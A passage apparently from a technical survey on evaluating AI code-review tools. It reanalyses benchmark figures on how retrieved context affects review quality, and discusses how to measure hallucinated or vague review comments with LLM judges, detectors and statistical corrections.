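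Another problem is that the code added to the prompt from the changed files always came from the version before the change. For the `d.dial` change, the middle prompt would have shown the function with the old two-argument call next to a diff with the new three-argument call. A model might mistake the old code for the current code and report a problem that the change had already fixed. Showing the new version would fix this, and the prompt might not need to be shorter.

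The fall was also uneven. On pull requests where the evidence was elsewhere in the same file, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score dropped from 0.22 to 0.10 with the middle prompt. Where the evidence was on the changed lines, it stayed about the same, at 0.18 and 0.19. If the extra code had simply distracted the model from the changed lines, its score should have fallen there too. However, the appendix says that these pull requests received no code from related files, so they had less to distract the model.

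This unevenness makes the average fall look larger than it would on the whole benchmark. Pull requests whose evidence lies elsewhere in the file make up 40% of the sample but only 21% of all 350. Weighting the scores by the benchmark's actual mix roughly halves Sonnet's fall between the leanest and middle prompts, from 0.05 to 0.02. DeepSeek V3's fall shrinks less, from about 0.05 to 0.035.

None of this shows whether the added context caused more hallucinations. Kumar mentions increased hallucination with the fullest prompt but reports fabrication rates, which range from 19% to 42%, only as averages over all three prompts. A score can also fall because a model finds fewer issues or writes less actionable comments. The request for four to six issues acted as a quota, which probably raised fabrication rates with every prompt.

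The "fabricated" label depends on what each prompt contained, so it should, if anything, have favoured the fuller prompts. The scores fell anyway, so the extra material probably did make these reviews worse in some way. But even the fuller prompts were short by current standards, and the result doesn't show what happens when a reviewer receives 20,000 tokens of accurate, up-to-date code.

### A drop of 31% that disappears

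*AACR-Bench* covers 200 pull requests from 50 projects in ten programming languages. Its list of known issues contains 1,505 review comments that software engineers checked, most of them originally written by language models. The engineers also recorded how much context a reviewer would need to make each comment:

| Context needed | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The diff hunk alone | 754 | 50% |
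| The rest of the file | 518 | 34% |
| Other files or the pull request's description | 233 | 15% |

Half of the known issues therefore need nothing beyond the diff, which limits how much any retrieval method could add.

Five models reviewed the changes one hunk at a time, with the title and description in every prompt. In the first version, they received no other code. In the second and third, a search program added the three best-matching passages from the repository. One search used BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the hunk and gives rare words more weight. The other used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so it could find related passages with different wording. The fourth version used an agent.

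The main results table puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score at 14.46 without retrieval and 9.98 with BM25, a drop of 31%. But a second table breaks down the same model's recall by the context needed. With BM25, Claude found 46.68% of the issues that need only the hunk, 41.31% of those that need the file and 38.63% of the rest. Weighted by the number of comments, these give an overall recall of

(754 × 46.68 + 518 × 41.31 + 233 × 38.63) / 1,505 = 43.59%.

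The main table prints 35.75% for Claude and 43.59% for GPT-5.2. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.2 gives 35.75%, Claude's printed figure. All five calculated BM25 recalls match another model's row, but all ten recalls for the versions without retrieval and with embeddings match the correct rows.

Other figures in *AACR-Bench* also point to swapped labels. A separate breakdown by issue type also gives Claude a BM25 recall of 43.59%. GPT-5.2 wrote 2.35 comments per hunk without retrieval, which is closer to the 2.39 in the BM25 row that matches its recall than to the 1.75 in the row with its name.

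Moving each row to the model that it matches gives these F1 scores:

| Model | No retrieval | BM25 as printed | BM25 realigned | Change after realigning | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.46 | 9.98 | 14.64 | +0.18 | 13.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.71 | 15.59 | 9.98 | +0.27 | 8.94 |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.03 | 14.69 | 15.59 | −0.44 | 15.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.19 | 14.64 | 11.69 | −0.50 | 11.74 |
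| Qwen3-Coder | 14.00 | 11.69 | 14.69 | +0.69 | 14.36 |

No model's score changes by more than 0.7 points with BM25. Claude's large loss disappears, and so does the large gain the paper reports for DeepSeek. The paper's advice to match each model with its own retrieval method rests largely on these rows, so it loses most of its support. The repository page for *AACR-Bench* lists the January 2026 version as the only release and has no corrected results.

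### What the search failed to find

In the realigned figures, retrieval did not help even with the 233 issues that need wider context, where it ought to. Across the five models, the reviews found 31% of these issues without retrieval and 30% with either search method. The search seems to have rarely supplied the missing facts.

Without retrieval, models still found 31% of the issues that supposedly need the wider repository, partly because the category includes comments that depend on the pull request's title and description, which every prompt contained. Models can also guess a cross-file problem from the names in a hunk.

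An error case in *AACR-Bench* shows how little the search could contribute. A change to the file-sharing program Nextcloud replaced an old way of reading a setting with a call that uses the name `IConfig`. Claude warned that the file lacked an import for `IConfig`, then hedged by telling the author to add one "if not already present". BM25 had retrieved three passages that had nothing to do with imports: a plural rule from a translation file, the text `function()` and the number 33319.

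The missing fact was probably elsewhere in the diff. The hunk started at line 47 in the old file and line 48 in the new one, so earlier in the file, the change must have added one more line than it removed. In a change like this, that line was very likely the import. Claude reviewed each hunk separately, so the prompt for this hunk did not include the added line. Including all the hunks from the same file would probably have prevented the warning and added little to the prompt.

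The benchmark's researchers conclude from such cases that a model with poor retrieval does no better than one with no retrieval, and that it reliably catches only problems visible in the diff, such as spelling errors and style violations. The first claim fits the realigned scores. The second is too strong, since models using BM25 found some issues in every context category, but it suggests how poor retrieval could make a reviewer's comments more superficial without making them false.

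Adding embeddings may have made some models' reviews worse. Claude matched the same number of known issues with and without embeddings, but it wrote roughly 700 more comments with them, and its precision fell from 8.7% to 8.0%. F1 also fell for three of the other four models, though by less than a point each. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so such small differences could be due to chance.

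### Agents compared with fixed retrieval

The agent produced a much larger change. *AACR-Bench* ran all five models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Model | Precision: no retrieval | Precision: agent | Recall: no retrieval | Recall: agent | F1: no retrieval | F1: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.7% | 39.9% | 42.9% | 10.1% | 14.5 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.6% | 11.0% | 36.5% | 4.8% | 9.7 | 6.7 |
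| GLM-4.7 | 11.3% | 11.5% | 27.6% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 9.9% | 47.1% | 3.0% | 12.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 9.4% | 15.3% | 27.4% | 4.4% | 14.0 | 6.8 |

Going by these percentages, Claude wrote about 7,400 comments without retrieval, or 37 per pull request, and 645 of them matched a known issue. The agent wrote only about 380, or two per pull request, and 152 of them matched. With the agent, a developer would have far fewer unhelpful comments to read but would miss about three-quarters of the issues that the simpler reviewer found.

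The agent's higher precision could come from its access to the repository, its very different instructions, or both. Those instructions banned speculative problems, style preferences and general concerns about code quality, and required a separate check of each issue before the agent posted it. The prompt for the other versions called for detailed feedback, including on maintainability and readability, and gave a sample comment requesting documentation for a function.

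The instructions probably explain much of the lower recall too. Of the 1,505 known issues, 626 are maintainability or readability problems, and the agent was instructed not to raise many of these.

Some of the agent's figures are also inconsistent. Its overall recall with Claude is 10.1%, which is lower than its recall in each of the three context categories (11.95%, 16.84% and 13.77%). An overall average can't be lower than all of its parts. Qwen3-Coder's figures have the same problem.

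A likely reason is that the breakdowns left out some comments. The benchmark has 53 known security issues, but the agent's reported recall on them with Claude, 11.76%, matches finding six of 51 issues; six of 53 would be 11.32%. Perhaps the agent failed to finish some reviews, and only the overall figure counts their issues as missed. The average recall in the breakdown by context, about 14%, is still only a third of the recall without retrieval.

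*AACR-Bench* also gives an example of an agent supposedly misled by irrelevant code that "polluted" its context. Claude criticised the condition `if ty.lower().find("cha"):` in a Python program because `find` returns −1 when the text is missing and Python treats −1 as true, so the condition holds in almost every case. The researchers marked this comment as incorrect, but Claude was right about how Python behaves. The example is therefore not evidence that extra context misled the model.

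Later results show that agents don't always write few, precise comments. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same 200 pull requests. It compared Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each with its built-in review command, against the researchers' own review agent. Some of the researchers had also worked on the benchmark.

| Reviewer | Model | Comments | Precision | Recall | Tokens per pull request |
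|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5,980 | 7.2% | 28.9% | 5.7 million |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,200 | 15.9% | 12.7% | 2.1 million |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 266 | 27.8% | 4.9% | 0.5 million |
| OpenCodeReview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 889 | 33.9% | 20.0% | 0.4 million |
| OpenCodeReview | Claude Opus 4.8 | 465 | 37.8% | 11.7% | 0.4 million |
| OpenCodeReview | GPT-5.5 | 728 | 32.1% | 15.5% | 0.4 million |

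Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote about 30 comments per pull request, compared with two in the earlier test with Sonnet 4.5. Both could open any file in the repository, so the difference must come from the model, the version of the tool or the instructions. Letting a reviewer explore the repository therefore does not generally produce precision near 40%.

OpenCodeReview used far fewer tokens than Claude Code and had a higher F1 score with every model tested on both. It reviews each changed file separately and limits what its tools return, for example to 500 lines per file read. It then checks the comments against the diff alone and deletes those that the diff contradicts. On the `d.dial` change, this check should remove the claim that the new call no longer passes `hostName`. It should keep a claim about what `false` does, because the diff can't disprove it and the agent may have read the definition.

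Li and colleagues credit this second check with much of the gain in precision. But their experiment changed the choice of files, the tools and the final check at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered. It also didn't include a version that read only the diff. The results show that a reviewer can read much less and perform better, but they don't show that the extra reading caused Claude Code's false alarms.

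These models are no longer the latest. *AACR-Bench Harbor*, by osolmaz, repackages 57 of the pull requests to test newer agents, including an agent that uses GPT-5.6 Luna. Only a five-task trial has finished, and the planned study compares models, not amounts of context.

### Unhelpful, harmful and unused context

Added context does not help when it lacks the fact the reviewer needs, as with the translation rule in the Nextcloud case, or when the diff already shows the problem. *CR-Bench-v2*, a benchmark built from known defects in Python projects, leaves out any defect that a model judged impossible to infer from the code change. Extra files could therefore add little on this benchmark, even if they might be useful in practice. Having models criticise and revise their own reviews did raise the share of known defects found, by 3 to 13 percentage points depending on the model and the judge.

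A tester who sees no benefit from added context should therefore first check whether the test includes problems that need it. For the `d.dial` change, a defect in how `dial` handles `false` would be suitable, but a misspelled variable name on the changed line would not. The tester should then read the retrieved text for a few such cases to see whether it contains the fact needed to identify the problem. If a similarity search keeps returning other calls to `dial`, searching for the function's definition by name may work better.

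To show that added context is harmful, a tester has to keep the whole diff in the prompts with and without it, and find that the context leads to more false comments or fewer correct findings. If irrelevant text of the same length does not have this effect, one possible cause is that the context shows an outdated version of the code. For example, a reviewer might complain that `d.dial` receives two arguments. If the complaint disappears when the prompt shows the new version of the function, the problem was the outdated version rather than the amount of code.

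Reviewers can also leave available context unused. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) gave AI reviewers the full record of how a coding model had developed each change, in addition to the final diff and the repository. Average recall rose only from 23.0% to 25.9%. Recall rose in four of the six combinations of coding model and review tool but fell slightly in the two where GPT-5.6 Sol had written the code. The reviewers had to open the record with a tool, and the text they retrieved amounted to only about 10% of it.

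The small gain is therefore weak evidence about how useful the other 90% of the record was. Reading all of it might have helped, or the extra text might have made the useful parts harder to find. A tester can find out by putting the relevant passage, such as the coding model's stated reason for passing `false`, directly in the prompt.

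## Measuring hallucination in review comments

People can label a few hundred review comments by hand, but RovoDev, an AI reviewer at the software company Atlassian, writes over 40,000 a month (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, *HalluJudge*, 2026). To measure hallucination at that scale, testers can use a language model as a judge to compare each comment with the code. The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on how much of the code the judge is given.

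### Checking one claim at a time

Suppose a reviewer posts this comment on the `d.dial` change: "`d.dial` now gets a third argument, `false`. It turns off retries, so one brief network failure will break the connection. Please pass `true`." Following the labelling procedure described earlier, a person or model splits the comment into claims and gives each one a verdict. The checker also notes the lines that contain the evidence. If any claim is contradicted or unsupported, the whole comment counts as hallucinated.

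With the diff as the only evidence, the result is:

| Claim | Evidence in the diff | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `d.dial` now gets a third argument, `false`. | The removed and added lines | Supported |
| `false` turns off retries. | None | Unsupported |
| One brief network failure will break the connection. | None | Unsupported |
| Passing `true` would prevent this. | None | Unsupported |

The comment therefore counts as hallucinated, although its first sentence is true. The last claim was originally a request. Requests are neither true nor false, so the checker has to replace each one with the claims it implies.

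*TriQua* (2026) traces this approach to FActScore, a 2023 method for checking facts in ordinary text. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that splitting text into separate claims helps because one false claim is easy to miss among correct ones. Its system copies claims word for word, because a model that paraphrases them might silently correct the mistakes it is supposed to find.

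A claim copied word for word can be unclear without the sentence before it. To check "It turns off retries", for example, the checker needs to know that "it" is `false`. This seems to be a fairly small problem. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. They found that 13 made no sense without the surrounding text and one misstated the answer. The answers were about people and general knowledge, so claims about code may be harder to split.

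Deciding whether the evidence supports a claim seems to be harder. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also requires every part of a claim to hold. Its best system averaged 71% balanced accuracy across six test settings. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing would score 50%.

Requiring every claim to pass also makes long comments more likely to fail. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 19% of comments that make four true claims (1 − 0.95⁴). A tester can report the share of false claims as well as the share of hallucinated comments, but a reviewer can improve both by saying less, so the tester should also report the number of claims per comment.

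### How HalluJudge defines and scores a hallucination

HalluJudge is a set of prompts for judging review comments without a human comment to compare them with. For a diff *D* and a comment *C* made up of claims *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues define a grounding function:

*G*(*c*ᵢ) = 1 if at least one element of *D* directly supports *c*ᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

The comment is hallucinated if any claim fails:

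*H*(*C*, *D*) = 1 if *G*(*c*ᵢ) = 0 for at least one claim in *C*, and 0 otherwise.

The diff must support the whole claim. A partly correct claim gets a 0.

The judge itself gives each comment a score for how badly it fits the diff:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The diff supports every claim. |
| 1 | The diff supports most claims, with minor inconsistencies. |
| 2 | The diff supports some claims but not others. |
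| 3 | The diff supports very little of the comment. |
| 4 | The diff supports none of the comment or contradicts it. |

Under the formal definition, any score above 0 should count as a hallucination, because even a comment scored 1 can contain a claim that doesn't quite fit.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tried four ways of getting this score from a model:

- **Direct:** the prompt contains the definition and the scale, and the model returns a score with a short explanation.
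- **Few-shot:** the prompt also contains five examples, one for each score.
- **Multi-step:** the model traces each claim to lines in the diff, checks for support and conflicts, and then decides.
- **Tree of thoughts:** the model argues that the comment fits the diff, then that it doesn't. It also maps each claim to lines and asks whether the comment goes beyond the change. It then chooses the conclusion with the best evidence.

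Only the last two include explicit instructions to go through the claims one at a time.

The paper illustrates hallucination with a change to a Java program. The old code called `getUser` and waited for the result, while the new code calls `getUserAsync`, which lets the program continue while it waits. The reviewer's comment began, "This change looks vulnerable to SQL injection since getUserId() is used directly." An SQL injection attack slips commands into a database query. The diff contains no query, so nothing in it supports the warning.

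In another example, a comment suggested calling `isPresent()` on the result of `getHeader`, as if the result were an `Optional`, a Java wrapper for a value that may be missing. But the new code called `.length()` on the same result, which an `Optional` doesn't allow, so the diff contradicts the comment. Both the direct and tree-of-thoughts versions cited `.length()` as the evidence.

The tree-of-thoughts prompt is broader than the formal definition because it can count a true statement as a hallucination if the statement goes beyond the change, for instance by raising an unrelated security concern. To measure how often a reviewer is wrong, a tester should remove that part of the prompt and count off-target comments separately.

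### The test on 143 comments

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tested the judge on 97 merged pull requests from 14 Atlassian projects. RovoDev reviewed them with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 and wrote 143 comments. Two researchers independently labelled every comment against the diff, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled 32 comments (22%) as hallucinated and 111 as sound. Kappa was between 0.78 and 0.84, well above the 0.56 in Liu and colleagues' second pilot, perhaps because there were only two labels.

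| Strategy | Gemini 3: precision | Gemini 3: recall | Gemini 3: F1 | GPT-5.1: precision | GPT-5.1: recall | GPT-5.1: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of thoughts | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Direct | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Multi-step | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Few-shot | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The direct strategy with Gemini 3 cost about $0.009 per comment, and the tree-of-thoughts strategy cost about $0.014. For 40,000 comments a month, that comes to about $360 or $560.

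The paper defines recall as the share of hallucinated comments that the judge caught, but the table can't be showing that. Catching 27 of the 32 would give 0.84 and catching 28 would give 0.88, so 0.85 is impossible. The few-shot scores for GPT-5.1 have a similar problem. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here would be

2 × 0.75 × 0.64 / (0.75 + 0.64) = 0.69,

not 0.67, and rounding is too small to explain the gap.

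The likely explanation is that each figure averages the results for hallucinated and sound comments, weighted by how many there are of each. For example, the few-shot scores for GPT-5.1 fit a judge that caught 21 hallucinations, missed 11, raised 40 false alarms and passed 71 sound comments:

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated (32 comments) | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
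| Sound (111 comments) | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Weighted average | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

A judge that labeled every comment sound would catch no hallucinations, yet its weighted F1 would be 0.68, slightly better than that of the few-shot GPT-5.1 judge. Its weighted recall, which is the same as accuracy, would be 78%. Only the direct and tree-of-thoughts versions with Gemini 3 were more accurate.

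The best result is still useful, but less impressive than its score of 0.85 makes it seem. If the averages are weighted, Gemini 3's tree-of-thoughts scores are only consistent with the judge catching 18 to 23 of the 32 hallucinated comments, and with 64% to 72% of the comments it flagged being hallucinated. Tree of thoughts also got only five or six more comments right than the direct strategy, which could be chance. Averaging the scores from all four strategies didn't help; Gemini 3's F1 was 0.81.

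### Comparison with developers' ratings

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to 557 RovoDev comments. They report that up to 72% of the comments the judge passed had a thumbs-up. But 66% of all the comments (370 of 557) had a thumbs-up, so passing comments at random would do nearly as well.

The judge also rejected between 35% and 47% of the comments that developers liked. The last column below is an estimate from the published figures.

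| Judge | Liked share of passed comments | Share of liked comments passed | Liked share of rejected comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of thoughts, Gemini 3 | 67% | 65% | about 65% |
| Direct, Gemini 3 | 69% | 65% | about 62% |
| Tree of thoughts, GPT-5.1 | 72% | 54% | about 61% |
| Pass everything | 66% | 100% | – |

The judge that best matched the researchers' labels could barely distinguish the comments developers liked from those they disliked. The paper's headline figure of 67% alignment combines the first two columns, apparently as a harmonic mean. A judge that passed every comment would score 80% by the same calculation.

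Developers' reactions are a poor measure of whether a comment is correct, since a developer may dislike a correct comment because it is trivial. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the judge was wrong about hallucination, but a team using this judge as a filter would have lost more than a third of the comments that its developers liked.

### Choosing the evidence

Some of the rejected comments may have been true of code outside the diff. In the SQL example, the diff doesn't show what `getUserAsync` does. If that function builds a query by joining strings, the warning could be correct. A judge with only the diff can't distinguish a correct warning of this kind from an invented one, and under HalluJudge's definition both are hallucinations.

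The `d.dial` change shows how the verdicts depend on the evidence. Suppose the reviewer's prompt contained the diff and the definition of `dial`, and the definition shows that the third argument switches retries on or off. Suppose also that `CreateInternodeGRPCConnection`, in a file that wasn't in the prompt, calls `dial` with `true`.

| Claim | Diff as evidence | Prompt as evidence | Repository as evidence |
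|---|---|---|---|
| "The new call passes `false`." | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| "Passing `false` turns off retries." | Unsupported | Supported | Supported |
| "`CreateInternodeGRPCConnection` passes `true`." | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |
| "Passing `false` turns off certificate checking." | Unsupported | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| "The new call no longer passes `hostName`." | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |

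A judge that sees only the diff gives the same verdict to the true claim about retries and the false one about certificates. This is especially misleading in a comparison of reviewers given different amounts of context, because a reviewer with more context will make more claims about other files.

Suppose two reviewers each post ten comments. One sees only the diff and writes eight true comments about it and two false guesses. The other can read the repository and writes five true comments about the diff, four true comments about other files and one false comment.

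| Reviewer | Hallucination rate, judged by the diff | Hallucination rate, judged by the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the diff | 20% | 20% |
| Can read the repository | 50% | 10% |

The reviewer with more context made half as many false comments, but the judge that sees only the diff would give it a hallucination rate two and a half times as high.

The repository is therefore the right evidence for measuring how often a reviewer is wrong. The prompt, which for an agent includes every file it opened, is a poor standard for comparing reviewers because it differs from one to the next. But it helps explain why a reviewer was right or wrong. If the prompt contradicts a claim, the reviewer had the fact and failed to use it. If the repository supports a claim but the prompt doesn't, the claim was a correct guess or came from training data.

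A tester who can use only a diff-based judge should count claims that contradict the diff separately from claims that the diff doesn't support. A claim that contradicts the diff is wrong however much context the reviewer had, so the count of contradictions is fair to both reviewers in the example.

A judge needs tools to use the whole repository as evidence. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of bugs from real projects, uses such a judge to check its own list of bugs. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, can run code in a read-only copy of the repository, fixed at one version. It may remove a bug only if it cites acceptable evidence, which excludes the fix's commit message and the text of its issue and pull request. A similar rule would suit review comments, since a description can be wrong about what the code does. The copy used to judge review comments must include the proposed change, or the judge will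 check comments on new code against the old version.

Some claims in review comments can't be checked even with access to the repository, such as predictions about how users will behave or claims that depend on a private service. *Mind the Gap* (2026) suggests how common such claims can be, although it concerns a system that maintains documentation. Three model judges checked 1,121 statements. By majority, they labeled 245 correct, 57 incorrect and 813 unverifiable, with no majority on the other six. The error rate is 19% if the unverifiable statements are left out and 78% if they count as errors, a difference that would not have been visible if the judges had used only two labels.

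### Cheaper detectors

Liu and colleagues tested whether simpler measures could replace a judge. These measures don't check what a comment says. They look for signs that a model was unsure or wasn't using the diff:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | The average probability or raw score (logit) that a model gives the words of the comment |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, averaged over the comment |
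| Similarity | How close the comment and the diff are when a model turns both into lists of numbers |
| Attribution | How strongly the diff, or only its changed lines, influences the words of the comment |
| Comparison with a human comment | How many words the two share, or whether one follows from the other |

The confidence scores can come from a different model than the one that wrote the comment. Liu and colleagues, for instance, ran Llama 3.1 on comments by other models and recorded its confidence in each token. A tester could therefore use an open model to score comments from a commercial one.

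They scored each detector by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated comments 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound comments 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The hallucinated comment scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a hallucinated comment with a sound one, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

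With the three models' comments pooled, all 26 detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.57. The best was Llama 3.1's average logit, but unexpectedly, higher confidence was associated with hallucination. That fits the comment about `tlsClientConfig`, which consisted largely of familiar names from the diff. A detector that works for one reviewer may be useless for another. This one scored 0.71 on CCT5's comments but only 0.48 on Llama 3.1's own and 0.45 on Qwen2.5's.

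Combining the measures with logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from several numbers, raised the ROC-AUC to 0.69. Without the human comments, which a tool in daily use wouldn't have, the ROC-AUC was 0.66. Liu and colleagues fitted the combination to the comments they had labelled, so it could do worse on new ones.

The version without human comments has a reported accuracy of 81.6%, which is no better than the base rate. About 359 of the 440 comments in the analysis were hallucinated, so a detector that labeled every comment hallucinated would also have been 81.6% accurate. The version with all the measures reached 82.7%, or about five more correct answers.

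The base rate is high because the analysis compared hallucinated comments only with those that were informative or matched the human comment. It left out about 350 of the 792 labelled comments, mainly those labelled unsure or uninformative, which a detector in daily use would also have to handle.

A detector with an AUC of 0.69 is not accurate enough to delete comments automatically. It might help a tester choose which comments to read first, but the tester would still need a random sample to estimate the hallucination rate.

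### Validating a judge

A judge should be tested against human labels before anyone relies on its hallucination rates. People should label a random sample of comments without seeing the judge's verdicts, using the same evidence that the final rate is meant to be based on, whether that is the diff or the whole repository. In the HalluJudge test, the people and the judge both used the diff. Their agreement shows how well the judge checks comments against the diff, but not how well it identifies false claims about the repository.

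The tester then needs to estimate the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of hallucinated comments it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of sound comments it passes. Estimating sensitivity can take many labels because hallucinated comments may be rare. If 22% of comments are hallucinated, as in the HalluJudge test, finding 100 of them means labeling about 450 randomly chosen comments.

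A tester can also check whether the judge responds to the code or only to how plausible a comment sounds. Song, Haque and colleagues (2026) do this in *CIVER* by repairing the defect that a comment describes. A good judge should stop accepting the comment after the repair but keep accepting it after an unrelated edit. For example, if `false` turns off retries, the comment "This call turns off retries" becomes wrong when the tester changes `false` to `true`, but stays correct when the tester renames a variable. Their trained checker distinguished defective code from its repaired version in 77% of matched pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

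A second judge should come from a different model family than the reviewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because the judge and the model make some of the same mistakes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also gave extra support to other models from their own family. The effect isn't universal. In *Mind the Gap*, an extra judge from the same family as the documentation system called 164 statements incorrect, while the panel of outside judges called 57 incorrect.

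A second judge from another family can reveal such biases, but agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is similar to checking a claim. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For *k* judges with an average correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes is roughly

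*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and two judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.4. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, so people should read a sample of the comments on which the judges agree, as well as those on which they disagree.

**Correcting the rate.** If the true hallucination rate is *θ*, the share of comments that the judge flags will be

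*p* = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity).

The first part is the hallucinations it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *θ* gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 300 of 1,000 comments. On a separate human-labelled set, it flagged 80 of 100 hallucinated comments and passed 85 of 100 sound ones. The corrected rate is

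(0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.65 = 23%.

Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 32%. Judging 10,000 comments would narrow it only to about 13% to 31%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled set. Labelling another 200 sound comments would narrow it more, to about 16% to 30%, if specificity stayed the same.

The correction can mislead when a tester compares two reviewers but measures the judge's error rates on only one of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judge quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.18 on those from Gemma 3. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models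 made the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that appeared to rule out the correct ranking.

A diff-only judge could cause the same reversal in a context comparison. Suppose a fuller prompt lowers the true hallucination rate from 20% to 12%. The judge catches 80% of hallucinations with either prompt, but its specificity falls from 90% to 75% because more of the sound comments mention other files.

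| | Bare diff | Fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 12% |
| Share the judge flags | 24% | 32% |
| Corrected with the bare diff's error rates | 20% | 31% |
| Corrected with each prompt's own error rates | 20% | 12% |

The added context appears to have made hallucination more common in the raw figures, and the shared correction makes the apparent harm larger. The tester needs human labels for comments from both prompts to get the right answer.

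## Measuring vagueness and irrelevance

A reviewer's comments can contain no false claims and still waste readers' time. For example, "Please ensure errors are handled" is almost never false, because at most it implies that the code might not handle some error, which is true of most programs. Catching such comments requires separately measuring whether a comment is about the particular change and whether it gives the author something to do.

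*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) assessed 269 of ChatGPT's review comments that matched no human comment and classed 86 of them (32%) as generic. Of these, 44 asked if additional changes were needed, 34 asked the author to double-check the change, and 8 summarised it. Another 68 comments were not meaningful. One warned that two log messages would duplicate each other, but they were in different branches of the code, so only one could appear at a time. A truth check could catch that mistake, but the results suggest it can miss many generic comments, such as requests to double-check the change.

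### Word overlap with a human comment

Most studies of generated review comments measure how closely they resemble human reviewers' comments, according to *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026). The usual measure is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. Its common form counts the runs of one to four words that the two texts share.

Suppose a human reviewer of the `d.dial` change wrote, "Please replace the bare `false` with a named constant." A model's comment that "readers won't know what this Boolean does" would raise the same concern without sharing any words with the reviewer's comment. Like ROUGE-1, BLEU can also give a false comment a high score.

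A model can also make a good point that the human reviewer didn't. *CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2025) describes a code change where the human asked about a function's speed and a model pointed out that a condition was odd and would rarely be true. Both comments were valid, but the model's had a BLEU score of only 0.0458 out of 1.

A model can score higher on BLEU than others and still write more vague comments. On the comments that Liu and colleagues labelled, CCT5 had the highest BLEU score of the three models, at 6.53 out of 100, against 5.73 for Qwen2.5 and 5.25 for Llama 3.1. It also had the most hallucinations and by far the most uninformative comments.

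*Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022), which introduced the CodeReviewer dataset, notes that a change can have many valid comments, so it also reports human ratings of how informative and relevant each comment was. Sun and colleagues still used BLEU as a secondary measure in 2026. They scored each list of comments by the one most similar to the human's, so adding generic comments to a list does not directly lower its score.

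### How CRScore works

CRScore replaces the human comment with a list of points that a review might address.

1. A language model writes claims about what the change does and what it might imply. Naik and colleagues trained Magicoder, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, for this task, using claims that GPT-4 had written for 1,000 changes. Code analysis tools add warnings, such as unused variables, and "code smells", which are signs of poor design such as an overlong method.
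2. An embedding model measures how similar each point is to each sentence of the comment. A sentence matches a point if their similarity is above a threshold, *τ* = 0.7314.
3. Three scores summarise the matches.

With *R* as the set of sentences in the comment, *P* as the set of points and *s* as the similarity, the scores are:

Conciseness = (number of *r* in *R* with max over *p* of *s*(*p*, *r*) > *τ*) / |*R*|

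Comprehensiveness = (number of *p* in *P* with max over *r* of *s*(*p*, *r*) > *τ*) / |*P*|

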